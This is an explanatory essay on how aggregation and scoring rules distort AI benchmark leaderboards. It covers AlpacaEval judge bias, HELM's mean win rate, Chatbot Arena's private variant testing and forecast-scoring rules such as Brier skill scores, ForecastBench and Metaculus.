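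However, all three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the bias exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. The test included only five models, most of them far apart in score, so it can't show whether the bias would reorder closely matched models.

Choosing an unrelated reference model would not solve this. Suppose all models are equally good, but the judge favours its own family enough to raise that family's win rate against other models from 50% to 60%.

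| | Reference related to the judge | Unrelated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model related to the judge | 50% | 60% |
| Unrelated model | 40% | 50% |

The related model leads by 10 points in both columns. A related reference makes it harder for unrelated models to reach a 50% win rate, which matters when a company announces that its model beats GPT-4. But the bias in the ranking comes from the judge, so reducing it requires an unrelated judge or several judges from different families.

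Judges can also share biases unrelated to model family. AlpacaEval's maintainers warn on PyPI, a software distribution site, that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

### References that grow old

A fixed reference gets less useful as models improve. The first version of AlpacaEval compared models with Davinci003, an early OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced it with the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the default judge. As of March 2025, the project's last code change was on December 27, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects. Testing toolkits such as EvalScope still offer the benchmark, though EvalScope uses the same judge without supporting length control.

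Today's leading models are several generations ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. They probably beat it on most prompts, so few prompts can distinguish between them, just as few could when o3 won so often.

Arena-Hard has changed more. Its first version had 500 prompts and used GPT-4-0314, from March 2023, as the reference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists 72 models, led by o1-mini with an average of 0.79 out of 1. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts and appears to use o3-mini as its reference, since Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists that model at exactly 50. If so, it was a good choice for the models of 2025, because o3-mini gave the largest share of informative prompts of the 22 references that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested.

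The current reference model won't remain a good choice as models improve, because a reference works best when it is about as strong as the models being compared. Replacing it spreads the scores out again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. For example, DeepSeek R1's 57.4 on version 2.0 and o1-mini's 0.79 on the first version come from different prompts as well as different references.

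## HELM and Chatbot Arena: scores that depend on the other models entered

AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed opponent. HELM and Chatbot Arena compare the models with one another, so nobody has to choose an opponent, but a model's score can change when someone adds another model.

HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a benchmark suite from Stanford University. Its original leaderboard scored models by their mean win rate across 16 scenarios, each a dataset or group of datasets that tests something like question answering or summarization. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that HELM first averaged a model's results within each scenario, so each scenario counted as one win or loss against every other model, whatever the margin. They studied a pool of 37 models, so each model had 36 opponents per scenario.

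### Entering a slightly worse copy

Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks, so A's win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. B's developer then enters a copy of B that is slightly worse on every task. The copy beats A on the same two tasks as B does.

| | Against A | Against B | Against the copy | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Copy of B | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

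B now leads A by 0.7 to 0.6, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on most tasks.

One copy matters less in a large pool. Suppose each model has n opponents and A leads B by g in mean win rate. Entering the copy adds 1 to the sum of B's win rates and p to the sum of A's, where p is A's win rate against the copy. B therefore overtakes A if n × g is less than 1 − p. With 36 opponents and p = 0.6, one copy can overturn a lead of up to 0.011, and five copies up to 0.055.

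The copy has to beat A on at least one task, because if it loses to A on every task, p is 1 and the gap in the sums stays the same. But the added model doesn't have to be a near-duplicate of B. In an example from Perlitz and colleagues, one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks and another scores 12, 12 and 8, so the second leads by two tasks to one. If a model that scores 9, 9 and 9 joins them, the first two both have a mean win rate of 0.67. Adding another model that scores 9, 9 and 9 would put the first model ahead, 0.78 to 0.67.

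### Davinci2 and Cohere XXL

Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's two leading models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison also included the smaller Cohere Medium.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Developers often release a model in several sizes, trained in similar ways. The sizes tend to be good at the same things, with the largest a little better at all of them, so the smaller ones have the same effect as the copies in the example. Stanford later saw this pattern on a newer HELM leaderboard, where larger models beat smaller ones from the same family on every scenario, with a single exception among Meta's Llama models. A company that releases four sizes therefore tends to give its largest model an advantage that a company with only one model doesn't get.

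A developer could also do this on purpose. Perlitz and colleagues describe entering many versions of a model, each altered to get one sentence wrong in every scenario. They don't expect anyone to try it, but they argue that a model's score should improve only when its results do.

The swap is weaker evidence about the two models themselves, because HELM's scores barely distinguished its top models. When Perlitz and colleagues resampled the scenarios, neighbouring models at the top changed places 22% of the time. This fell to 14% when they counted each dataset separately instead of grouping datasets into scenarios.

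When HELM averages a model's win rates, it also skips any scenario for which the model has no result, so a missing result can raise the average. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would average 0.6. Without a result on the third scenario, it would average 0.9 and rank above a model with 0.8 on all three.

### Stanford's move to mean scores

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has since dropped mean win rate. Its newer leaderboards, such as the one in *HELM Arabic* (2025), rank models by the plain average of their scores. When CRFM launched the HELM Capabilities leaderboard in 2025, it explained that mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison and that small differences in scenario scores can reverse ranks.

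HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from later that year, shows how much the choice matters. It tests 11 models on five tasks with very long inputs. Stanford published the mean scores below, and the mean win rates are calculated from its published task scores, counting each tie as half a win.

| | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 (1st) | 0.92 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 (2nd) | 0.65 (5th) |
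| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 (3rd) | 0.70 (3rd) |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 (4th) | 0.67 (4th) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 (5th) | 0.72 (2nd) |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap ranks when the scoring rule changes. Maverick beats mini by 0.161 to 0.160 on summarizing novels. The old rule counts this as a full win, which cancels mini's lead of 0.64 to 0.55 on a question-answering task.

Further down, Amazon Nova Premier, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout tie exactly, with a mean win rate of 0.49. If Stanford removed GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest models, Nova Premier would lead the other two. If it removed Palmyra X5 instead, Nova Premier would fall behind both, even though neither removal would change the three models' mean scores.

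The drawback of the plain average is that tasks with widely spread scores count for more. Scores on the novel-summarizing task range only from 0.110 to 0.176, while those on one of the question-answering tasks range from 0.56 to 0.88. Going from the worst score to the best therefore adds 0.013 to a model's mean on the first task and 0.064 on the second. Llama 4 Scout has the highest summarizing score of the 11 models but ranks eighth overall.

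Still, the average is better for a leaderboard that keeps adding models, because its flaw is at least constant and visible. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, however, its leaderboards will get no new evaluations, and volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026.

### One weak entrant on one task

Min-max scaling, which gives the worst model in the pool 0 and the best 1, has a similar fault. In one *TML-Bench* competition, agents predict which customers will leave a bank. They are scored by AUC, the chance that a random customer who leaves is ranked above a random customer who stays, so guessing gives 0.5. With 20 minutes per run, the best model scored 0.928, the strong models clustered above 0.92, and Nemotron-3-Nano scored 0.813.

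The range on this task is therefore at least 0.115, so two good models that differ by 0.005 are at most about 0.04 apart after scaling. If the worst model had scored 0.918, the range would have been 0.010 and the same two models would have been 0.5 apart. If the model that trails on this task leads by 0.3 on another, removing Nemotron from the pool would move it from ahead to behind overall.

A very weak entrant thus leaves a task with almost no effect on the ranking of good models. In another *TML-Bench* competition, many models scored within a few ten-thousandths of each other. Without an outlier to widen the range, scaling would stretch those gaps across most of the scale. On a leaderboard open to anyone, a developer whose model was poor at one task could shrink its deficit there by entering a second model that failed badly at only that task.

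*TML-Bench* scales scores separately for each time limit, then takes each model's best result. In the bank competition, MiniMax-M2.1 gets the maximum score of 1 because its AUC of 0.927 was the highest in the four-minute runs. GPT OSS also gets a 1, for an AUC of 0.928 in the 20-minute runs. A model can therefore get full marks for a lower raw score if the other models did worse under the same time limit.

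### Chatbot Arena's ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed tasks because its voters write their own prompts. It launched in 2023 with Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the group that started the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which is fitted to all the votes together. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

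Unlike a plain win rate, Bradley-Terry takes the strength of opponents into account, so a model can't climb just by meeting weak ones. It also doesn't need every pair of models to meet. But it gives each model a single number, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for that to work: the sample of matches must be unbiased, matches must link all the models directly or indirectly, and preferences must be transitive.

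In the earlier circular example, A beats R, R beats B and B beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The three tie if every pair meets equally often. But if the site never matches A with B, A scores 120 points above R, and R scores 120 points above B. A then leads B by 240 points, even though voters comparing them directly would prefer B. If the site instead never matches A with R, R ranks first and A last.

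Copies can also distort Bradley-Terry rankings. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks models in the same order as mean win rate. Fitted to the example of A, B and the copy, it places B about 53 points above A.

This is much less likely with real voters, because they will split almost evenly between two nearly identical answers. Arena counts those single votes, whereas HELM compares averages over whole scenarios, so a slightly worse copy loses every time. In the example, B would have to win more than 80% of votes against its own copy to pass A, and no ordinary near-copy would lose that badly.

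Uneven matching is a more realistic worry. Singh and colleagues found that from January to March 2025, some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47. Of the 205, 64% were open models. A retired model is never matched against later ones, so its rating depends on chains of comparisons like the one that put A above B.

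The operators' policy is to weight votes so that sampling rates don't bias the scores. Weighting can correct for pairs that are compared too often or too rarely. In the circle of A, R and B, it would restore the tie if A and B had been compared only a few times, but it can't help when a pair was never compared, because there are no votes to weight.

### The best of many tries

The best-known finding in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about private testing and has little to do with the pool. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 in the same three months. Developers could see each variant's rating privately and choose which one to release, while the other scores stayed unpublished. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which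 ranked second.

Picking the highest of several scores can raise the reported score in two ways. Some of the winner's lead may be luck, because a rating from a few thousand votes is uncertain. The rest may be real, because the variants differ and voters prefer some of them. Fresh votes would remove only the part due to luck. Neither effect depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, unlike the circle of A, R and B, which would mislead even with unlimited votes.

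Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily, and puts the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

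A rough calculation supports the operators, but only on the effect of luck. If a model wins about half of n votes, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest-rated of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. With 27 variants, the excess is 13 points, which raises the predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to just under 52%.

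Such a small gain can still change ranks. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from their company, Cohere, without telling the leaderboard's operator, LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can exploit the noise by publishing only the higher score.

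Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality between the versions. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people prefer, which is fair for a developer's own use. But it gives a company with 27 candidates an advantage in the ranking over an equally capable company with only one.

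Chatbot Arena first replied publicly that it only publishes the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, objected that a company could still submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, which rewards gaming and hides how the rest did. The objection is right because the company chooses what to release after seeing the ratings.

Meta had also entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customized for human preference, not the version people could download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version.

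The two sides also dispute who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to all developers. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclose this.

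Private testing also gives a developer prompts from real Arena users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the site's data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. They also trained a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. As LMArena points out, Arena-Hard's judge isn't human, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain in human votes, but it does show that a developer can improve a model on this kind of prompt without making it much better at other tasks.

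### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena did neither. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants and see the results privately, and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps those rules.

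If a model collected votes before its release, Arena now labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score listed before the full release must also confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models.

The label deals only with luck, and how well it does so depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes put its score 13 points too high. If the site pools those votes with 2,000 fresh ones, the score will still be about 8 points too high. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the bias at once. Arena can do this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes since July 1.

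Arena now also shows, next to each model's rank, the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The ranges for the two identical Aya models would probably have overlapped, which would have been a warning to readers not to trust the order.

Other changes correct biases in the votes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation, much as AlpacaEval did for answer length.

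In its newest change, on November 18, 2026, Arena added "stable score anchoring" and a view of the raw scores to its separate leaderboard for AI agents, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Anchoring ties a scale to chosen models so that a score doesn't drop merely because stronger models are added. This makes scores easier to compare over time, but if it only shifts or stretches the scale, the models stay in the same order.

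## Probability forecasts: relative scores that reward dishonest reports

A forecast such as a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong by itself, so evaluators score it against what happens. Under some scores that are relative to another forecaster, a forecaster expects a better result from reporting a probability they don't believe. Running times and win rates don't have this problem.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

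The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

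q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so the honest report is best. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no report has a better expected result than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

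Many reasonable-looking scores reward dishonest reports. Suppose the score is the distance between the reported probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% but 0.30 from reporting 100%.

### Dividing by a reference forecaster's score

Suppose a benchmark divides each Brier score by a reference forecaster's Brier score on the same question, then averages the ratios. If the reference forecast is r, the expected ratio is

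q(1 − p)² / (1 − r)² + (1 − q)p² / r²

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best report:

p = [q/(1 − r)²] / [q/(1 − r)² + (1 − q)/r²]

If the forecaster's belief q and the reference forecast r are both 0.8, the two terms are 0.8/0.04 = 20 and 0.2/0.64 = 0.3125, so the forecaster's best report is 20/20.3125, or about 0.985, rather than the 0.8 they believe.

This happens because the ratio divides by the reference's score, which depends on the outcome. A reference forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes an error count 16 times as much when the event happens, so moving the forecast towards the outcome with the higher reference probability improves the expected score.

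The formula is simpler in odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds to report equal the forecaster's own odds times the square of the reference's odds.

| Belief | Reference | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 80% | 87.3% |
| 80% | 30% | 42.4% |

Honest reporting gives the best expected score only when the reference forecast is 50%. If the reference is 80%, a forecaster who thinks the event is unlikely can score best on average by calling it 87% likely.

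The rule also misranks forecasters. Take five questions on which the reference says 80%, and suppose the event happens on four of them.

| Report on every question | Average Brier score | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 1.00 |
| 98.5% | 0.194 | 0.31 |

The exaggerated forecasts are 21% worse by the Brier score but look more than three times as good by the ratio. A developer could get this advantage by applying the odds formula to a model's finished forecasts. It could also arise without intent to deceive, because training a model to lower the average ratio would make it overconfident.

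The geometric mean makes the choice of reference harmless for running times, but it makes relative scores for probability forecasts worse. A forecast of 100% has a Brier score of 0 if the event happens, and a single 0 makes the geometric mean 0. A forecaster could answer every question with 0% or 100% and get a perfect score by being right once.

### Subtracting instead

If the benchmark subtracts the reference's score, the result is (p − x)² − (r − x)². The forecaster's report doesn't affect the second term, so the honest report is still best. The expected difference is (p − q)² − (r − q)², so an honest forecaster expects to beat the reference by (r − q)², the square of the difference between their forecasts.

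Subtracting a reference score also can't change the ranking of forecasters who all answer the same questions, as the company preprint *Beyond Brier* points out, because everyone's total changes by the same amount.

*A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025), which suggests new rules for a weather-forecasting contest, argues that a player's forecast shouldn't depend on what the player thinks others will forecast. Subtracting a reference score from the player's score meets that standard, but dividing by the reference score doesn't. Earthquake researchers have had the same problem with the parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters in effect bet against one another. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that this score is proper only in a specific situation. Under an improper score, a wrong model can get a better expected score than the model that generated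 the data.

### The classical skill score

Meteorologists usually average first and divide afterwards. If B is a forecaster's average Brier score and B_ref is the reference's, then

skill score = 1 − B / B_ref

The reference gets 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 1, so this is a normalized score with two references. The leaderboards that report errors relative to a naive forecast also average over many predictions before dividing.

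Gneiting and Raftery write that skill scores of this kind are "generally improper", even if the underlying score is proper, because B_ref depends on the outcomes. When the reference forecasts poorly, B_ref is large and the forecaster's own errors count for less. A forecaster therefore gains by making its errors smaller when the reference does well, even if that makes them larger when the reference does badly.

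This is the same ratio as before when there is only one question. As the number of questions grows, good and bad luck average out, so B_ref becomes more predictable. The table gives the best report when each event independently has an 80% chance of happening and the reference forecast is always 80%.

| Number of questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 87.2% |
| 100 | 80.6% |

In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy found that skill scores can encourage hedging, which here means reporting something other than one's belief. A skill score calculated separately for each forecast may encourage considerable hedging, while one calculated for a whole collection of forecasts generally encourages only a little. With about 100 or more forecasts, the collective score is approximately strictly proper.

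That reassurance depends on the forecasts being independent, a condition Gneiting and Raftery state when they report the result. A hundred questions about the same election could behave more like a handful of independent ones.

The fault disappears if B_ref doesn't depend on the test outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the example of a long-term rate. If it rained on 30% of days in earlier records, the evaluator can set B_ref to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and dividing by 0.21 only rescales the score. Evaluators often take the rate from the test period instead, and then the skill score is proper only in the limit of many forecasts.

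Mason claimed in print in 2004 that the Brier skill score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery reject this claim, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson. The review *Forecasting* (2020) lists the Brier skill score among the improper scores that people still commonly use.

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that proper scores that average over separate questions give different unskilled forecasts different expected scores. A skill score of 0 therefore doesn't mark the point where skill begins, although people like skill scores because it seems to. If an event happens 10% of the time, always saying 10% scores 0.09 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.15 has a skill of −0.67 against the first and 0.40 against the second.

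A score that treats all unskilled forecasts alike is called equitable, and some meteorologists say that equitable scores discourage hedging. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) explains that they use "hedging" in a different sense, to mean relabelling forecasts after the outcomes are known in order to improve the average.

### When only first place pays

Under a proper score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but a contestant may care only about coming first. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written in collaboration with Nuño Sempere, points out that trying to finish among the prizewinners differs from trying to be accurate, and that the difference is larger when there are fewer questions.

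Suppose a contest has ten questions, each about an independent event with an 80% chance of happening. Nine forecasters report 80% every time, and the tenth knows this. The lowest Brier score wins, and the organizers break ties by drawing lots.

| Tenth forecaster's report | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.170 | 38% |
| 100% | 0.200 | 13% |

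Reporting 90% beats the honest forecasters whenever at least nine of the ten events happen. It makes the expected score worse but nearly quadruples the chance of winning. Reporting 100% is too extreme, because a single miss loses the lead.

With 100 questions, reporting 90% wins only about 9% of the time, so it is no longer worthwhile. Reporting 81% still wins 46% of the time and worsens the expected Brier score by just 0.0001. More questions therefore reduce the exaggeration but don't remove the incentive for it. Real rivals also disagree with one another, so a forecaster would usually have to move further from the truth to stand out.

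A developer can also improve its chance of winning by entering more than one model. In the ten-question contest, it could enter one that reports 81% and another that reports 79%. One of them would finish first 70% of the time, though neither is as accurate as the honest forecasters. This resembles testing many variants on Chatbot Arena and publishing the best, except that here the gain comes entirely from luck.

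Organizers can reduce the incentive to gamble by spreading the prize money. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* describes a payout rule that the forecasting platform expects will make it much rarer for the top forecaster to take 90% or more of the pool. Some incentive remains under any such rule. Prizes can't be negative, so a forecaster heading for last place loses nothing by taking wild risks.

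### How current AI leaderboards score forecasts

ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval test how well language models predict real events. ScoringBench tests tabular models, which predict one column of a table from the others. All three start with proper scores but make them relative in different ways.

| | Basic score | What makes it relative | Is honesty the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions | Brier | Subtracts the market's score | Yes |
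| ForecastBench, other questions | Brier | Subtracts estimated difficulty | Yes, with a standard estimate |
| ForecastBench, headline figure | Brier | Takes a square root after averaging | Almost, with many questions |
| FutureEval | Logarithmic | Subtracts other forecasters' scores | Yes |
| ScoringBench | Several proper scores | Ranks models or standardizes their scores | Not exactly |

### ForecastBench

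The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, asks 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half are generated from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. Models join at different times and answer different questions, so a plain average would favour models that were given easier questions.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the institute's solution, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. For other questions, a statistical model splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the forecaster's part is a weighted combination of Brier scores, and the weights depend on which forecasters answered which questions, not on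 the outcomes. Honest reports therefore remain best, although the estimates can shift when other models enter.

The adjustment appears to improve rankings substantially. Dominus (2026) relays results in *The Copier Line* from the institute's simulations, which compared rankings under several rules with the forecasters' true order.

| Rule | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
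| Peer score (difference from other forecasters) | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score (difference from a reference's score) | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulations concern unequal sets of questions, not dishonest forecasts, and the institute was testing its own rule.

Subtracting the market's score makes forecasters with harder questions look too good. Dominus finds that when the market's Brier score rises by 1 unit from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67.

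This matters for the comparison with superforecasters, forecasters who excelled in earlier tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024, and newer models have answered different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but it is right to object in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is extrapolated, not head-to-head. The effect seems small, however. When Dominus allowed for the mix of questions, the superforecasters' adjusted market score improved slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

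### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench switched its headline figure to the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 50% scores 50%, and perfect forecasts score 100%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote, wrongly, that the index is strictly proper because it keeps the order of Brier scores. The institute published a correction after two readers pointed out the mistake.

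With a single question, the square root of (p − x)² is the distance between p and x, which rewards reports of 0% or 100%. Taking the square root preserves the order of scores once outcomes are known, but a forecaster has to choose a report beforehand, and the average of a square root differs from the square root of an average. The problem shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. For ten independent questions with a true probability of 70%, Kučinskas and colleagues found that the best report was very close to 70%, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

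The switch left the leaderboard's order unchanged because the institute takes the square root after averaging. If it had taken the root on each question first, models would have ranked by average distance, and the order would generally have differed. The switch did change the projected date for language models to catch up with superforecasters. With the same data, the straight-line trend moved that date from March to May 2027.

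The index is also hard to compare over time. On market questions, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all such questions back to the adjusted score before taking the root. Dominus calculates that this average rose by 36.9% in four months. As a result, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Every forecaster gets the same addition, so this doesn't affect the ranking on a given day. But comparing a new model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would underrate the model.

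### Copying the market

An honest forecast can still depend on someone else's forecast, such as a market price. In ForecastBench's tournament, forecasters see each market's price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

A proper score can't discourage relying on the market price, because the price is often the best estimate available to a model. But relying on it makes the score overstate the model's forecasting ability. When ForecastBench ran its own baseline models without the price, they typically scored about 51.5 on the index, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored about 68.1.

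Dominus estimates that submitting the market price would have scored 70.9 in August, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. Of 527 sets of forecasts tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better, after allowing for the number of tests. So most of the differences between models on this part of the leaderboard come from how much each one loses by departing from the market price.

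### Metaculus

Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = q, so the score is also strictly proper.

An older tournament rule, which Metaculus calls the relative log score, divides a forecaster's probability by the community's median and takes the logarithm. If the forecaster said 80%, the median was 40% and the event happened, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the rule subtracts the median's log score from the forecaster's. It is therefore proper, unlike a ratio of Brier scores, as long as the forecaster's own report doesn't noticeably move the median.

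FutureEval compares pairs of AI models using what Metaculus describes as "essentially differences in log scores", and estimates one number per model from these differences. Metaculus calls this number a skill score, but unlike a classical skill score, its calculation doesn't divide by a reference's score. GPT-4o's score is set to 0 by convention, and setting another model's score to 0 instead would shift every score by the same amount.

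Metaculus also runs tournaments where developers' bots compete for $175,000 a year, so prize incentives apply even though the score is proper. It compares bots with people by holding a separate tournament for professional forecasters on some of the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which prevents the kind of copying seen on ForecastBench.

### ScoringBench

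*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares models on 101 datasets where the answer is a quantity, such as a house price, and the forecast is a probability distribution. One of its main scores is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities by adding up the forecast's squared error at every possible threshold.

The scores are proper within each dataset, but neither of the two rules for combining datasets keeps them exactly proper. One rule averages each model's rank, which rewards beating rivals by any margin, much like a contest for first place. The other subtracts the average score of all the models on a dataset and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. The standard deviation depends on the outcomes, so dividing by it has the same defect in principle as the classical skill score. With up to 3,000 test cases per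 dataset, the distortion is probably tiny.

Both rules also depend on the pool of models being compared, but their rankings agree well in practice. Across 44 metrics and 51 models, the average correlation between the two rankings was about 0.97, and it was 0.99 for CRPS. The top two models by CRPS had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, a difference too small to separate them.

The choice among proper scores can matter more. Landsgesell and colleagues found that model rankings change with the scoring rule, and they cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings by the Brier and logarithmic scores correlated at only 0.15. To see how two proper scores can disagree, suppose that 19 of 20 events happen.

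| Report on every question | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.050 | −0.35 |
| 80% | 0.070 | −0.29 |

The Brier score ranks the overconfident forecaster above the cautious one, and the logarithmic score reverses that order. The Brier penalty for one question can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a single confident mistake can outweigh 19 good forecasts. In the long run, both scores would rank a forecaster who knew the true probabilities first, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Which of them is better depends on how much a confident mistake would harm the user.

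Landsgesell and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report several proper scores, and that users in high-risk settings choose one that reflects how serious each kind of error is for them. They also warn that developers who don't know the scoring rule in advance may prepare their models for the wrong kind of error. However, publishing several scores lets a developer advertise whichever one ranks its model highest.

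## Which aggregation rules keep rankings honest

No aggregation rule avoids every fault in the earlier cases. How many a rule can avoid depends on what the task scores mean, for example whether a 10-point gap on one task is comparable with a 10-point gap on another. Most of the answers come from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its theorems apply to leaderboards if we treat tasks as the people and models as the options.

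The table shows which aggregation rules remain possible if the ranking must not depend on arbitrary units or on which other models are entered. The exact conditions follow.

| What the task scores mean | Example | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order counts | Essays in order of quality | One task decides |
| Each task has its own arbitrary unit and zero | Ratings on a chess-style scale | One task decides |
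| True zero, arbitrary unit, all scores positive | Running times | Weighted geometric means |
| True zero, arbitrary unit, negative scores possible | Game points above random play | One task decides |
| All tasks share a unit | Seconds, or percent correct | Weighted sums, and others if the zero is shared too |

### When only the order counts

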